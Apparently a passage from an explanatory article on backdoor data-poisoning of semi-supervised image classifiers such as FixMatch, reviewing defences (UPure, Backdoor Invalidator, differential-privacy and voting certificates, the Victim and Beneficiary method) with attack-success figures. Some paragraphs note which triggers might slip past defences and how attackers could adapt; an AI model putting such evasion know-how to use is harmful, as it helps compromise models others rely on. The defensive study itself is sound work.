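The fine pattern turns into a uniform increase in brightness, while the coarse one survives almost intact.

UPure changes only patterns that vary quickly both across and down the image. It therefore leaves vertical stripes intact, however narrow they are, because they don't vary from top to bottom. Nobody appears to have tested whether stripes would plant a strong backdoor in FixMatch, but they would cover the whole image and repeat, as Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend for a trigger.

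Backdoor Invalidator might still stop a coarse trigger, because complementary learning and mixing don't depend on the pattern's frequency. Complementary learning alone reduced the grid trigger's success rate to 1.2% on CIFAR-10. An attacker might respond by making the poisoned images harder to recognise or by poisoning more of them.

The published tests leave these possibilities open. The UPure experiments used the grid and a less visible pattern also designed around image frequencies. Wang and colleagues tested five attacks, but three succeeded at most 35.8% of the time against undefended FixMatch on CIFAR-10. Neither study included the corner triggers that worked well in Connor and Emanuele's experiments.

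### Can a defence come with a guarantee?

A certified defence has a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result. Differential privacy can provide such a guarantee by limiting the effect of each training example and adding noise to the updates. Adding one example can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stricter limit. For n examples, the factor is at most e^(nε).

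This guarantee becomes useless after a few poisoned images. Suppose ε is 1 and a model has a 1% chance of calling a certain truck a frog. With one poisoned image, the chance is at most 2.7%. With three, the limit is 20%, and with five it is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attack. Carlini says that defences of this kind work only against attacks with fewer than three or five poisoned examples, and his own attack used about 50.

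Another defence is to divide the unlabelled images into groups, train a separate model on each group and take a majority vote. Each poisoned image can change only one model's vote. But 50 poisoned images could switch 50 votes and erase a lead of 100, so guaranteeing the result against them would require more than 100 models. On CIFAR-10, each model would have fewer than 500 unlabelled images to learn from, and the victim would have to run FixMatch more than 100 times.

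The theorems for UPure and Backdoor Invalidator don't offer this kind of protection. UPure's theorem assumes that a trigger stops working once enough of the high frequencies have changed, which is what a security proof would need to show. For Backdoor Invalidator, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, complementary learning leads to the same best classifier as ordinary training. This supports the method's accuracy but doesn't limit what an attacker can do.

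### Semi-supervised learning as a defence

Semi-supervised learning can protect a model when the attacker has falsified the labels. If someone adds a trigger to a picture of a truck and labels it "horse", the victim can discard the label and let the model assign a new one. If the model recognises the truck, it labels the picture "truck", and the picture no longer links the trigger to "horse".

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train a clean model on poisoned data without any images known to be clean. They train two networks. The "victim" is meant to learn the backdoor so that it can help identify poisoned images. The "beneficiary" is the model the user wants.

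The victim model first trains briefly on all the data. Triggers are easy to learn, so its predictions soon become confident on the poisoned images but stay uncertain on most others. It then trains only on the images with low-entropy predictions, which makes it even more sensitive to the trigger. The beneficiary model starts by training on the remaining images and their labels, using strong augmentation that blends the most influential part of each image with another image.

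In the last stage, the beneficiary also trains on the suspicious images, with pseudo-labels in place of their original labels. If it has already partly learned the backdoor, it may again label a truck that carries the trigger as "horse". Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the victim's prediction from the pseudo-label. If the victim gives "horse" a probability of 0.98, the weight of that label falls from 1 to 0.02. If the victim gives "horse" a probability of only 0.2 for a clean horse picture, the weight falls only to 0.8.

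The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, as the later parts of the defence are added. The first four attacks falsify labels. The last, CL-16, poisons only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels.

| Attack | No defence | Filtering and augmentation | With semi-supervised training | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
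| Blend | 99.76 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| WaNet | 95.84 | 25.16 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| Dynamic | 95.18 | 50.01 | 28.79 | 1.13 |
| CL-16 | 96.93 | 2.09 | 3.29 | 1.01 |

Semi-supervised training helped most against WaNet and Dynamic, whose poisoned images the filter had often missed. It slightly increased the success rate of the other three attacks, because the beneficiary gave some poisoned images the target label again. Subtracting the victim's predictions corrected this. Semi-supervised training also raised clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, since the model could learn from images that the filter had set aside.

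Discarding labels doesn't help when the poisoned images are labelled correctly. An older defence in the same tests, which first learns features without labels, reduced the success rate of BadNets to 3.06% but left that of CL-16 at 91.08%. Discarding labels wouldn't stop the grid attack on FixMatch either, because the model itself gives the poisoned images their correct label.
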